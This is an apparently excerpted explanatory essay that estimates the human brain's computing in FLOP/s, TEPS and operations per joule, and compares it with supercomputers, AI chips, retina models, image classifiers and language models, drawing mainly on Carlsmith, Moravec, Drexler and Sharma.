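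Levy and Calvert don't give a figure in FLOP/s, but their results imply limits. At Landauer's minimum energy per erasure, 0.1 watts is enough to erase 3.4 × 10^19 bits per second. If each FLOP erases eight bits, the limit is 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about twice LineShine's Linpack speed. The seven-layer network's total for the cortex, 3.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s, would be nine times the limit even if each FLOP erased only one bit. Unless the cortex computes reversibly or uses much more power for computing than Levy and Calvert estimate, most of that arithmetic must be needed only to imitate neurons.

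They also find that neurons compute about 10^8 times less efficiently than the physical ideal. Dividing 3.4 × 10^19 by 10^8 gives about 3 × 10^11 bits per second for the whole cortex, or around 20 per neuron.

Their other result leads to a count of signals. Two calculations put the number of synaptic transmissions needed to make a neuron fire at 2,500 and 2,000. With 16.3 billion cortical neurons firing at 0.1 to 1 Hz:

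- Low end: 16.3 × 10^9 × 0.1 × 2,000 ≈ 3 × 10^12 transmissions per second
- High end: 16.3 × 10^9 × 1 × 2,500 ≈ 4 × 10^13 transmissions per second

This estimate is lower than most values for R, partly because it covers only the cortex. It may also leave out spikes that reach a synapse without releasing transmitter. Sharma cites Levy and Calvert to support a central estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, but 4 × 10^13 transmissions per second would equal that only if each transmission counted as about 250 FLOPs.

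Computers also use more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites figures of about 2 × 10^-14 joules to add two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 × 10^-9 joules to fetch them from memory, about 64,000 times as much. LineShine uses 1.9 × 10^-11 joules per FLOP on Linpack. That is about a thousand times the energy of the addition but far less than that of the fetch, because Linpack reuses the numbers it fetches.

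### Counting links instead of operations

Because both systems devote so much of their resources to communication, AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes comparing them on that instead. Its unit, traversed edges per second (TEPS), comes from the Graph500 ranking, which tests how fast a computer can search a large random network of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). The computer starts at one node, follows every link to its neighbours, then every link from those neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. The score is the number of links divided by the time. The search needs hardly any arithmetic, so the score depends mostly on how fast the computer can look things up in memory and send messages between processors.

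A brain can't run this test, but its neurons are nodes and its synapses are links, and each synaptic event sends a signal along one link. The brain's TEPS is therefore the same quantity as R, and AI Impacts' estimate of 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 is the one given above for synaptic events. TEPS has the advantage of not requiring a value for c, but the comparison assumes that following a link in the test carries about as much information as a spike. TEPS also leaves out communication within neurons.

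In 2014 the leading machine, Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, near the bottom of the brain's range. NVIDIA has since announced a record of 4.1 × 10^14, on a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips. Graph500 lists Fugaku at 1.39 × 10^14. Both figures are within the brain's range, so large machines are roughly level with a brain when measured in TEPS.

The comparison is approximate. The H100 cluster searched a network with 35 trillion links, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses. Each node in the standard test has an average of 32 links, while AI Impacts gives each neuron 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing links. AI Impacts expects these differences to matter little, and notes that the brain's connections may be easier to follow than random ones if more of them are local. But unlike a brain, which sends signals only through its own network, a computer can search any network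 that fits in its memory.

### Turning links into FLOP/s

AI Impacts also converted its estimate to FLOP/s. In eight supercomputers, the median ratio was 1.9 billion TEPS for every teraflop (10^12 FLOP/s), and the mean was 1.7 billion. If the brain had the median ratio, the sums would be:

- Low end: 1.8 × 10^13 ÷ (1.9 × 10^9) ≈ 9,500 teraflops, or about 10^16 FLOP/s
- High end: 6.4 × 10^14 ÷ (1.9 × 10^9) ≈ 337,000 teraflops, or about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

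AI Impacts says it did not investigate whether the brain's ratio is similar to a computer's. One way to test the assumption is to see whether other computers share it. The table below repeats the calculation with Fugaku's Linpack speed and with the theoretical 8-bit peak of the H100 cluster:

| Source of the ratio | Billion TEPS per teraflop | FLOPs per link | Implied total for the brain (FLOP/s) |
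|---|---|---|---|
| Eight supercomputers, median | 1.9 | 530 | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku, Linpack | 0.31 | 3,200 | 6 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 |
| 8,192 H100s, 8-bit peak | 0.025 | 40,000 | 7 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^19 |

The ratio differs by a factor of about 75 between the top and bottom rows. Part of this difference comes from the lower precision and from using a peak instead of a measured speed, but even with an ordinary Linpack score, Fugaku's ratio is six times lower than the median. By this method, the brain's total rises whenever engineers add arithmetic units faster than they improve networks and memory, even though the brain has not changed.

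The number of FLOPs per link is the same quantity as c. Using the supercomputers' ratio assumes that each synaptic event is worth 530 FLOPs, a figure that reflects how those machines happened to balance arithmetic and communication. If an event is worth one FLOP, the brain's ratio is 1,000 billion TEPS per teraflop, about 500 times the supercomputers' median. The cortex's energy budget also suggests that it uses far more energy for communication than for computing. I see little reason to give the converted figure any weight, but the TEPS estimate is about as good as the synapse counts and firing rates behind it. Carlsmith thought communication estimates might be informative but didn't vet them.

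### Operations per joule

The claim that the brain is far more efficient than any computer is probably more common than the claim that it is faster. Both depend on the same uncertain estimate of the brain's total operations per second, because efficiency is operations per second divided by power in watts, or operations per joule.

LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, as much as 2.1 million brains, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). Its efficiency is:

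2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s ÷ (4.222 × 10^7 W) ≈ 5.2 × 10^10 FLOPs per joule

El Capitan does slightly better, with 6.1 × 10^10 FLOPs per joule at 29.7 megawatts. The Green500, which ranks the same machines by efficiency, had KAIROS in Toulouse, France, in first place in June 2026, with 7.3 × 10^10 FLOPs per joule. KAIROS draws only 46 kilowatts and runs at 3.05 petaflops. (Dividing that speed by that power gives 6.6 × 10^10, probably because the efficiency score comes from a separate run tuned to save power.)

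For the brain, the same sum with 20 watts gives a different answer for each total:

| Total assumed for the brain (FLOP/s) | FLOPs per joule | Compared with LineShine | Compared with KAIROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (Freitas) | 5 × 10^10 | about the same | 0.7 times |
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 10 times | 7 times |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 960 times | 680 times |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 96,000 times | 68,000 times |
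| 1.6 × 10^21 (seven-layer network) | 8 × 10^19 | 1.5 billion times | 1.1 billion times |

The brain is more efficient than LineShine if it performs more than about 10^12 FLOP/s, and almost every estimate is higher than that. But its estimated advantage ranges from tenfold to over a billionfold.

The brain may be more or less energy-efficient than AI chips, depending on how many operations per second it performs. Sharma assumes that current AI hardware achieves 10^12 FLOPs per joule in real use, at 16-bit precision or lower. A brain performing 10^13 FLOP/s would be half as efficient, and one performing 10^15 would be 50 times as efficient. Sharma gives a peak of 2.5 × 10^13 four-bit FLOPs per joule for Nvidia's R200 chip, so a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s would be only twice as efficient as that chip. Sharma concludes that the brain is roughly 30 to 3,000 times more efficient than current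 AI hardware, but this assumes that the brain performs at least 10^15 operations per second.

The estimated power a computer would need to match the brain depends on the assumed number of operations per second, and Sandberg remarks that assuming a number and then calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capability of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a million million times the brain's power. Sandberg calculated that this implied about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, at the 25 nanojoules per operation typical of computers then in use. At LineShine's efficiency, that many operations per second would take about 8 gigawatts, but if the brain's total is 10^15 FLOP/s, the computer would need only 19 kilowatts.

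Counting links per joule avoids this problem. At 20 watts, the brain's 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS equal 9 × 10^11 to 3.2 × 10^13 links per joule. The best machine in Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) list for small networks reached 2.2 × 10^10, so the brain was 40 to 1,400 times as efficient. This is better evidence for the brain's advantage than any figure in FLOPs, because it depends only on synapse counts, firing rates and power.

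All these ratios also depend on which power is counted. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) argues that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only when they state where the system ends and which energy uses they include. A brain can't run without a body, which uses about 100 watts in total if the brain's 20 watts are a fifth of it. Counting the whole body's power would cut the brain's calculated efficiency by a factor of five. Similarly, Sharma notes that cooling and power conversion typically add 20 to 50% to the electricity a data centre uses for computing.

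### Efficient and fast

Efficiency alone doesn't show which system performs more operations per second. KAIROS is about 40% more efficient than LineShine, but LineShine is 720 times faster because it is much bigger and uses over 900 times the power.

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, LineShine performs 2,200 times as many operations per second but uses 2.1 million times as much power. The brain would be both faster and more energy-efficient than LineShine only if it performed more than 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At any total between 10^12 and 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which covers Carlsmith's whole range, the brain is more efficient but slower.

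## Estimates from tasks that both brains and machines perform

A functional estimate starts from a task instead of from neurons or energy. It takes the FLOP/s a machine needs for a job that part of the brain also does, then divides by that part's share of the brain:

total for the brain = machine's FLOP/s for the task ÷ fraction of the brain that does the task

If a program needs 10^10 FLOP/s to do the work of a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^10 ÷ 10^-3 = 10^13 FLOP/s. This method doesn't require deciding how many operations a synaptic event counts as. But it assumes that the program does the same job as the tissue, and that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per gram or per neuron as the part being compared.

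### Moravec's retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand it unusually well, and engineers have written robot vision programs that do similar work. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the retina has about 100 million neurons, of which a million send fibres to the rest of the brain. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling differences in brightness across the patch (an edge) or over time (motion). The sums are:

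- One edge or motion detection: about 100 computer instructions
- One image: 100 × 10^6 patches = 10^8 instructions
- Ten images per second: 10^9 instructions per second
- The whole brain, with 100,000 times the retina's volume: 10^14 instructions per second

The first two lines assume that the retina detects only edges and motion. Carlsmith lists other functions, such as anticipating where a moving object will be and signalling when an expected flash fails to appear. People stop being able to tell separate frames apart at about ten images per second, the rate used in the estimate, but they can notice flicker at up to 50 flashes per second. The figure of 100 instructions comes from Moravec's experience with robots, and Barak Pearlmutter, an expert Carlsmith consulted, expected it to be accurate.

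The last line is the least certain because it assumes that all brain tissue does as much computation per unit volume as the retina, and because it depends on the retina's volume. Moravec's ratio implies a volume of 0.015 cubic centimetres, while Sarpeshkar's measurements give 0.4. With the larger volume, the ratio falls to about 4,000 and the brain's total to 4 × 10^12.

Moravec had earlier scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The neuron counts in the 1998 text, 100 billion for the brain and 100 million for the retina, would give only 10^12. Moravec came to prefer scaling by volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Sandberg objected that the retina and the brain are built too differently to scale by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

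Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he says is probably too few to simulate a neuron. The other totals aren't meant to cover a simulation of the brain either.

### Networks that predict the retina's spikes

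More recent models of the retina need far more arithmetic, partly because their task is harder: they predict when individual ganglion cells, which send fibres to the brain, will fire. Carlsmith calculates how much arithmetic two of these models require.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network that uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOPs to predict the activity of one salamander retinal cell for one second. Nearly all of that computation can serve many cells at once, so the amount per cell depends on how many cells the network predicts. With 2,500 cells, predicting each one takes about 10^7 FLOP/s, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina of a million cells. With ten cells, a typical number in an experiment, it takes 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per cell, or 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the retina. Carlsmith uses the lower estimate but isn't confident about the right number of cells.

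Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate retinas and a two-layer network that feeds its previous state back in with each new image:

- First layer: (31 × 31 pixels + 50 earlier values) × 50 units = 50,550 multiplications
- Second layer: (50 + 50) × 50 units = 5,000 multiplications
- With one addition for each: about 111,000 FLOPs per step of 0.83 milliseconds
- Per second: about 1.3 × 10^8 FLOPs

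With a separate network for each of a million cells, the retina needs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith scales all three retina figures up to a brain in several ways:

| Scaled by | Factor | From Moravec's 10^9 | From 10^13 (Maheswaranathan) | From 10^14 (Batty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
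| Mass or volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

Totals based on the same small piece of tissue therefore differ by a factor of 100 million. LineShine's Linpack speed of 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s is higher than most of them but lower than the largest.

The high figures probably reflect the networks' design more than the retina's computation. The first layer does most of the arithmetic in both networks. The designers chose its size, and nobody has shown that a smaller one would fail. The salamander network also does more computation than an ordinary image classifier. It uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the activity of 2,500 cells from an image of 50 × 50 pixels. EfficientNet-B2, which identifies the main object in a photograph, can process ten colour images a second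 with half as many FLOP/s, even though each image has 20 times as many pixels. To do this it has to find edges, as the retina does.

The retina models are incomplete. Their designers trained them on a narrow range of images, and they don't adapt to changing light. The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, since it learns less than the cortex and has fewer connections and less feedback. Moravec argued that evolution may instead have given the retina more computing power for its size than average brain tissue, because vision matters so much for survival. Carlsmith treats the retina models as weak evidence for a high estimate of the brain's total computing.

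### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex is closer to what people have in mind when they compare brains with computers. EfficientNet-B2 sorts images into 1,000 categories, and the right category is among its top five guesses 95% of the time. At least one person has scored 94.9% on the same kind of test. The network needs about 10^9 FLOPs per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

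The brain's side is much harder, because no part of the visual cortex only labels pictures. In one set of recordings from V1, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, the image accounted for more than 15% of the variation in firing in only about half of the monkeys' neurons. Among those, it accounted for 28% on average. A classifier's internal values could predict about half of that:

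0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.07

So the classifier accounts for roughly 7% of what V1 was doing. Some of the rest may have little to do with the image, because in mice, V1 activity also varies with the animal's movements and with where it thinks it is in a maze.

The classifier also falls short of human vision. People can probably recognise well over 10,000 kinds of object, and older classifiers lost 40 to 45 percentage points or so of accuracy on a harder set of real-world photographs. A network that copes better with such photographs needs about 100 times as many FLOPs. (Networks do have some advantages. When researchers flashed pictures for a fifth of a second, networks beat people by more than 5% on the kind of images they had trained on.)

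Carlsmith therefore picks a share of the brain and a multiplier for reaching human level:

| Estimate | Share of the brain | Multiplier for human-level vision | Total for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

These totals nearly match Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17, but the agreement means little because Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up". The result also depends on the visual task chosen. A network that locates every object in a picture needs about 300 times as many FLOPs as one that names only the main object.

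Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may not have an answer, even one as loose as "at least a millionth."

### Drexler's petaflop

Drexler was more confident. In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he concluded that a petaflop machine probably matches or exceeds the brain, based mainly on three AI systems. He compared the share of a petaflop machine that a task needs with the share of the brain's activity that a similar task needs, which avoided equating synapses with arithmetic. The last column below gives the share of the brain at which the machine would equal the brain.

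| Task | Machine's FLOP/s | Drexler's share of the brain | Total for the brain (FLOP/s) | Share that would give one petaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images a second | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 | 0.001% |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 | 0.0001% |
| Translating one sentence a second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 | 0.01% |

Drexler's conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact share of the brain each task uses. The brain would exceed a petaflop only if transcribing speech used less than a millionth of it, or about 86,000 of its 86 billion neurons. The threshold is 860,000 neurons for images and 8.6 million for translation. Drexler considers shares that small implausible.

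Drexler's conclusion depends much more on whether the tasks are the same. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, but a person listening to the same sentence also works out what it means, who is speaking and whether to believe them, and can't easily avoid doing so. Drexler acknowledges that image networks and human vision have less functional overlap at higher levels of processing, and that the translation system represented meaning in a very limited way. If human-level vision takes a network 100 times as large, as in Carlsmith's middle estimate, Drexler's total from images rises from 10^13 to 10^15, or one petaflop. If the task also uses only a tenth of the share of the brain that he assumed, the total reaches ten petaflops.

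### A current language model

The systems Drexler used date from 2014 to 2016. Language models now translate, write programs and answer questions, so they cover more of what people use their brains for.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (weight) in use takes about two FLOPs, like each input to an artificial neuron. Many models use only some of their parameters at a time. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 35 billion, but each layer divides most of its weights into 256 blocks and picks 8 of them for each token, according to RESMP-DEV's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-GPTQ-Int4*. That leaves about 3 billion active. Its successor Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released on 4 December 2026, also activates 3 billion, as 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports. For either model:

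- Per token: 2 × 3 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^9 FLOPs
- At 5 tokens a second, roughly the speed at which people read: 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s
- At 100 tokens a second: 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s

Both speeds are assumed, not measured on these models. The estimates also omit the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which increases with the length of the text. Even so, the estimated rate at the faster speed is well below the brain's 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. At reading speed, the model performs one FLOP for every 300 to 30,000 synaptic events in a brain.

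The older model scored 84.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, according to a table AxionML published with a compressed copy of the model. Experts with PhDs scored about 70% when OpenAI gave them the same test in 2024. The compressed copy, which uses a 4-bit format, scored 82.7%.

Speed alone doesn't settle how much computing an answer takes, because these models often write out long reasoning first. Suppose the model writes 10,000 tokens for one question and an expert thinks about it for half an hour:

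- Model: 10^4 × 6 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^13 FLOPs
- Expert: 1,800 seconds × 10^13 to 10^15 events = 1.8 × 10^16 to 1.8 × 10^18 synaptic events

The model again performs 300 to 30,000 times fewer operations than the expert's brain has synaptic events. A trained model needs surprisingly little arithmetic to beat experts at exam questions, though training it takes far more.

But during the exam, the expert's brain was also moving the eyes and processing what they saw, keeping the body upright and storing memories of the questions, whereas the model's weights stayed fixed. Nobody knows what share of those synaptic events went into the answers. If it was 1%, the share Drexler gave translation, the reading-speed figure scales up to 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. If it was 0.01%, the total is 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The model also scored only 22.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder academic test, so it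 doesn't match experts on all exam questions.

Open-weight models can also do longer tasks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they are about four months behind closed models, which handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours. But the strongest open models are larger than Alibaba's and use more operations per token.

### One task, several operation counts

Mistral Large 4 is a much larger open-weight model. It has a trillion parameters, about 52 billion of them active for each token (Gölge, 2026, in *Machine Learns*), so it needs about 10^11 FLOPs per token, 17 times as many as Qwen4-35B-A3B. Yet Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Qwen4-35B-A3B scores 25, according to 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). A functional estimate for the same brain would therefore be 17 times higher if it were based on Mistral's model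 instead of Qwen4-35B-A3B, assuming the same number of tokens per second and the same share of the brain.

Models that use about the same number of FLOPs per token can also differ in performance. Alibaba's own Qwen team lists a score of 73.4% on GPQA Diamond for an earlier model with 3 billion active parameters, about 11 points below Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The two models use nearly the same number of FLOPs per token, so they would give nearly the same functional estimate.

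The method measures how many operations one machine needs to perform a task with one program. That number can be enough for the task without being the minimum. It also doesn't measure how many operations the brain performs, because the brain may reach the same answer in a completely different way.

Mental arithmetic gives an extremely low estimate. Carlsmith notes that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes a great many spikes, while a computer needs one FLOP. If someone takes ten minutes and uses 1% of the brain, a computer needs only 1/600 FLOP/s to match them. The functional estimate for the whole brain is 100 times that, or one FLOP every six seconds. Carlsmith argues that recognising predators and food is a fairer test, because evolution didn't shape the brain for multiplying large numbers. But the estimate then depends on how well the chosen task suits a brain compared with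 a computer, and nobody knows how to correct for that.

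## Why more operations per second does not make a better computer

If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, LineShine performs about 2,200 times as many operations per second, but that wouldn't make it a better computer. The neuroscientist Burnett (2025) makes a similar point about the word "powerful" in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*. Physicists measure power in watts, so any AI system that draws more than the brain's 20 watts is, in that sense, more powerful than a brain.

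### What "equivalent" could mean

The statement that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s puts brains and machines on one scale. Carlsmith sorts the things people might mean by this into four groups:

| Meaning | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Performance alone | How few FLOP/s could do the brain's tasks by any method? | Nobody knows how efficient a program could be |
| Brain-like performance | How few could do them in a way that resembles the brain? | Someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be |
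| Findable performance | How many would a program need that people, or a process like evolution, could actually find? | The answer depends on how research turns out |
| Analogy with a computer | How many operations does the brain itself perform? | There is no standard operation to count |

Carlsmith illustrates the trouble with resemblance with the example of a 6502 microprocessor running the video game Donkey Kong. A copy could reproduce every transistor, every logic gate, or only the circuits that add numbers and pass on the results. Each copy would represent the chip accurately, but they would need different numbers of FLOPs to run. A copy of a brain could similarly reproduce its proteins, ion channels, synapses or whole regions. In 2002 the philosopher Paul Thagard counted proteins as well as neurons and estimated that the brain performs 10^21 calculations per second.

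A good definition should also give the right answer for a machine whose speed engineers already know, such as the V100 chip at 10^14 FLOP/s. Counting the operations needed to simulate every transistor gives a figure that is far too high. Counting the fewest operations that would produce the same results can give a figure that is far too low, because the chip may be running an inefficient program.

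Under one definition that Carlsmith finds promising, a system's FLOP/s figure is the number needed to match anything useful that a perfect programmer could make it do. For the V100, that is 10^14 FLOP/s. To apply the definition to a brain, we would first have to decide what counts as programming. If it means talking and teaching, the result depends on how well brains learn. If it includes adjusting synapses directly, the programmer might turn the brain into a different device.

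"The FLOP/s of the brain" has no single value, just as no single number of bricks equals a steel bridge. Carlsmith replies that an estimate is still useful if it shows that some number of FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks. For example, 10^15 FLOP/s could be enough even if it isn't "equivalent" to the brain in any deeper sense.

The true minimum may be much lower, but Paul Christiano expected the gap to be small for at least some tasks, because he thought the brain did them almost as efficiently as possible while using most of its resources. Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

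Carlsmith gives detailed probabilities for only one kind of model, which has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each doing roughly the job its counterpart does in the brain. The minimum computing speed such a model needs has about a 15% chance of being below 10^13 FLOP/s, 30% of being between 10^13 and 10^15, 30% between 10^15 and 10^17, and 20% between 10^17 and 10^21.

### Fewer operations with a better method

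Even between two ordinary computers, whose operations are counted in the same unit, the one that performs more operations per second can take longer to finish a job, such as sorting a million numbers from smallest to largest.

A slow way to sort a list of a million numbers is to search the list for the smallest number, set it aside, search the rest for the next smallest, and so on. The first search takes 999,999 comparisons, the second takes 999,998, and the total is about 5 × 10^11.

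Merge sort is much faster. It begins with a million lists of one number each and merges them in pairs into longer sorted lists. To merge two lists, the computer compares their first numbers, moves the smaller one to a new list and repeats. Each round of merging halves the number of lists and takes at most a million comparisons. After 20 rounds only one list is left, because 2^20 is just over a million. The total is at most 20 × 10^6 = 2 × 10^7 comparisons.

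Now give the slow method to the faster computer:

- Computer A, 10^12 comparisons per second, slow method: 5 × 10^11 ÷ 10^12 = 0.5 seconds
- Computer B, 10^9 comparisons per second, merge sort: 2 × 10^7 ÷ 10^9 = 0.02 seconds

Computer B finishes 25 times sooner, although A performs a thousand times as many operations per second. The gap widens as the list gets longer. For a billion numbers, A would take about six days and B about 30 seconds.

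Nobody knows how good the brain's methods are, and they probably vary by task. Carlsmith doubts that the neural resources people use to play noughts and crosses, draughts, chess and Go have any simple relation to the FLOP/s a machine needs to play as well as they do.

### Waiting for data

A processor can't work on numbers that haven't arrived. Sharma gives Nvidia's R200 chip a peak of about 50 petaflops with 4-bit numbers and a memory that delivers about 22 trillion bytes per second. A byte holds two 4-bit numbers. If the chip fetches a weight, does one multiplication and one addition with it and then needs the next, the sums are:

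- Weights delivered: 22 × 10^12 × 2 = 4.4 × 10^13 per second
- Operations: 4.4 × 10^13 × 2 = 8.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s
- Share of the peak: 8.8 × 10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^16) ≈ 0.2%

Doubling the number of arithmetic units would double the chip's rating without making this job any faster. To use the whole chip, a program has to do more than 1,000 operations with each number it fetches. Companies that run language models get closer to this by handling many users' requests together, so they can use each fetched weight for every request.

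Synapses avoid this delay because they store and process information in the same place. Adam Marblestone, another of Carlsmith's advisers, pointed out that a computer with separate memory may need extra operations to compensate. A computer can also run out of memory. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. He didn't have that much, so the program recalculated the connections at every time step.

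Carlsmith sets a V100 beside a brain on several measures. The communication figures for the brain are rough estimates by Christiano that Carlsmith did not check:

| Measure | V100 | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication (bytes per second) | 10^12 | 10^11 |
| Long-distance communication (bytes per second) | 3 × 10^11 | 10^9 |
| Memory (bytes) | 3 × 10^10 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

A V100 chip moves data 10 to 300 times faster than the brain, but the brain stores thousands of times as much. Matching the brain's memory would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together, those chips could perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, even if the task didn't need that much arithmetic.

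### Steps that have to wait for each other

Some jobs can't be divided up. In a treasure hunt where each clue gives the location of the next, a thousand searchers are no faster than one, because nobody can look for the third clue until someone has read the second.

Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If a neuron takes five milliseconds to gather its inputs and fire, and a chip takes one nanosecond (a billionth of a second) per step, a chain of neurons finishes in five seconds and the chip in a microsecond. The chip is five million times faster, and the rest of the brain's 86 billion neurons can't shorten the calculation by working in parallel.

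A supercomputer's high total of operations per second doesn't speed up a purely sequential job, because each step has to wait for the one before it. LineShine has almost 14 million processor cores, but such a job would use only one of them, at 1.55 billion clock ticks per second. A laptop that runs at 4 billion ticks per second, and does as much per tick, would finish first.

Most jobs are a mixture. If a job takes one processor 100 seconds and 10 of those seconds are sequential, the other 90 can be shared out:

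- 10 processors: 10 + 90 ÷ 10 = 19 seconds
- 1,000 processors: 10 + 90 ÷ 1,000 = 10.09 seconds
- 1,000,000 processors: just over 10 seconds

Going from a thousand processors to a million multiplies the operations per second by 1,000 and saves less than a tenth of a second.

Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do a great deal at each step. If someone recognises an object in half a second, at most 100 five-millisecond steps fit into that time. Slow neurons can still measure fast events. Some neurons in an owl's hearing system change their firing rate when the difference between a sound's arrival times at the two ears shifts by less than ten microseconds, about a hundredth of the length of a spike.

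### Unreliable signals and exact arithmetic

A 64-bit multiplication is accurate to about 16 digits every time, while a synapse may do nothing when a spike arrives. If 100 synapses each receive one spike, and each has a 25% chance of releasing transmitter, independently of the others, the average number of releases is 25, but the typical variation is about 4.3, or 17% of the average. With 30,000 synapses, the average is 7,500 and the variation is 75, or 1%.

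The brain needs 30,000 synaptic events to transmit a quantity to within 1%. Each extra digit of accuracy requires 100 times as many events, so the 16 digits of a 64-bit multiplication would require about 3 × 10^32. Counting each synaptic event as one FLOP credits the brain with 30,000 operations for sending a number that a machine could store and send in 8 bits.

The Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reject the explanation this seems to suggest, which is that the brain has so many neurons because they are unreliable. They estimate that each spike from a neuron carries about 2 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fibre in the optic nerve can signal the time of an event to within a millisecond, and a single neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two images as precisely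 as the monkey can. Some apparent noise may also be a signal about something the experimenter can't see, such as an itch.

*Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* gives a higher figure from a mathematical model, an average of 3.58 bits of information for each spike a neuron receives. Neurons can be precise even if their synapses are unreliable, because a cell can combine many unreliable inputs into one dependable output. If neurons do this, many of the synaptic events in R are repetitions that a machine with reliable parts would not need.

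### Silent neurons and multiplications by zero

If 1,000 input neurons all connect to the same 1,000 receiving neurons and only ten of the inputs fire, a machine that handles every connection multiplies each of the million connection weights by 1 or 0 and adds up the results, which takes about two million FLOPs. A machine that skips the zeros gets the same sums by adding only the weights from the ten active inputs, which takes 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 FLOPs.

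Both get the same totals, but the first performs 200 times as many operations. If both take a millisecond, the first has the higher FLOP/s. In practice, hardware that can't skip zeros wastes an estimated 50 to 98% of its multiplications, according to a white paper from the chip maker Cerebras that Carlsmith cites.

At an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 Hz, only one neuron in 1,000 to 10,000 fires in any given millisecond. Counting synaptic events leaves out the silent neurons, which is fair for a count of signals, but silence can also carry information. When a smoke alarm is quiet, you can infer that there is probably no fire, and a neuron that doesn't fire may similarly rule something out for the cells it connects to. The brain gets this information without any synaptic events, so R doesn't measure how much information is available to the brain.

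### Running a system and training it

A system's operations per second don't include the operations it took to make the system good at its task. The image classifier ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 FLOPs to label a picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games against itself during training. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that.

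Carlsmith warns that a machine fast enough to run a program as capable as a brain might exist long before anyone has the computing power or data to train such a program. People who compare models with humans also tend to confuse the computation needed to run a model with the computation needed to train it. If they count the model's training, they should also count the person's education.

It isn't obvious what to count as part of that education, but one option is everything the brain does while it grows up. At 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, the total over thirty years (about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds) is 10^22 to 10^24 events. At those adult rates, a newborn's brain would pass the 10^19 operations used to train ResNet-152 within 3 hours to 12 days. After its training, ResNet-152 can sort pictures into 1,000 categories, which no baby of that age can do. But the baby is also learning to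 see, hear and move, and will go on learning. The number of operations doesn't show what a system has learned or how efficiently it learned it.

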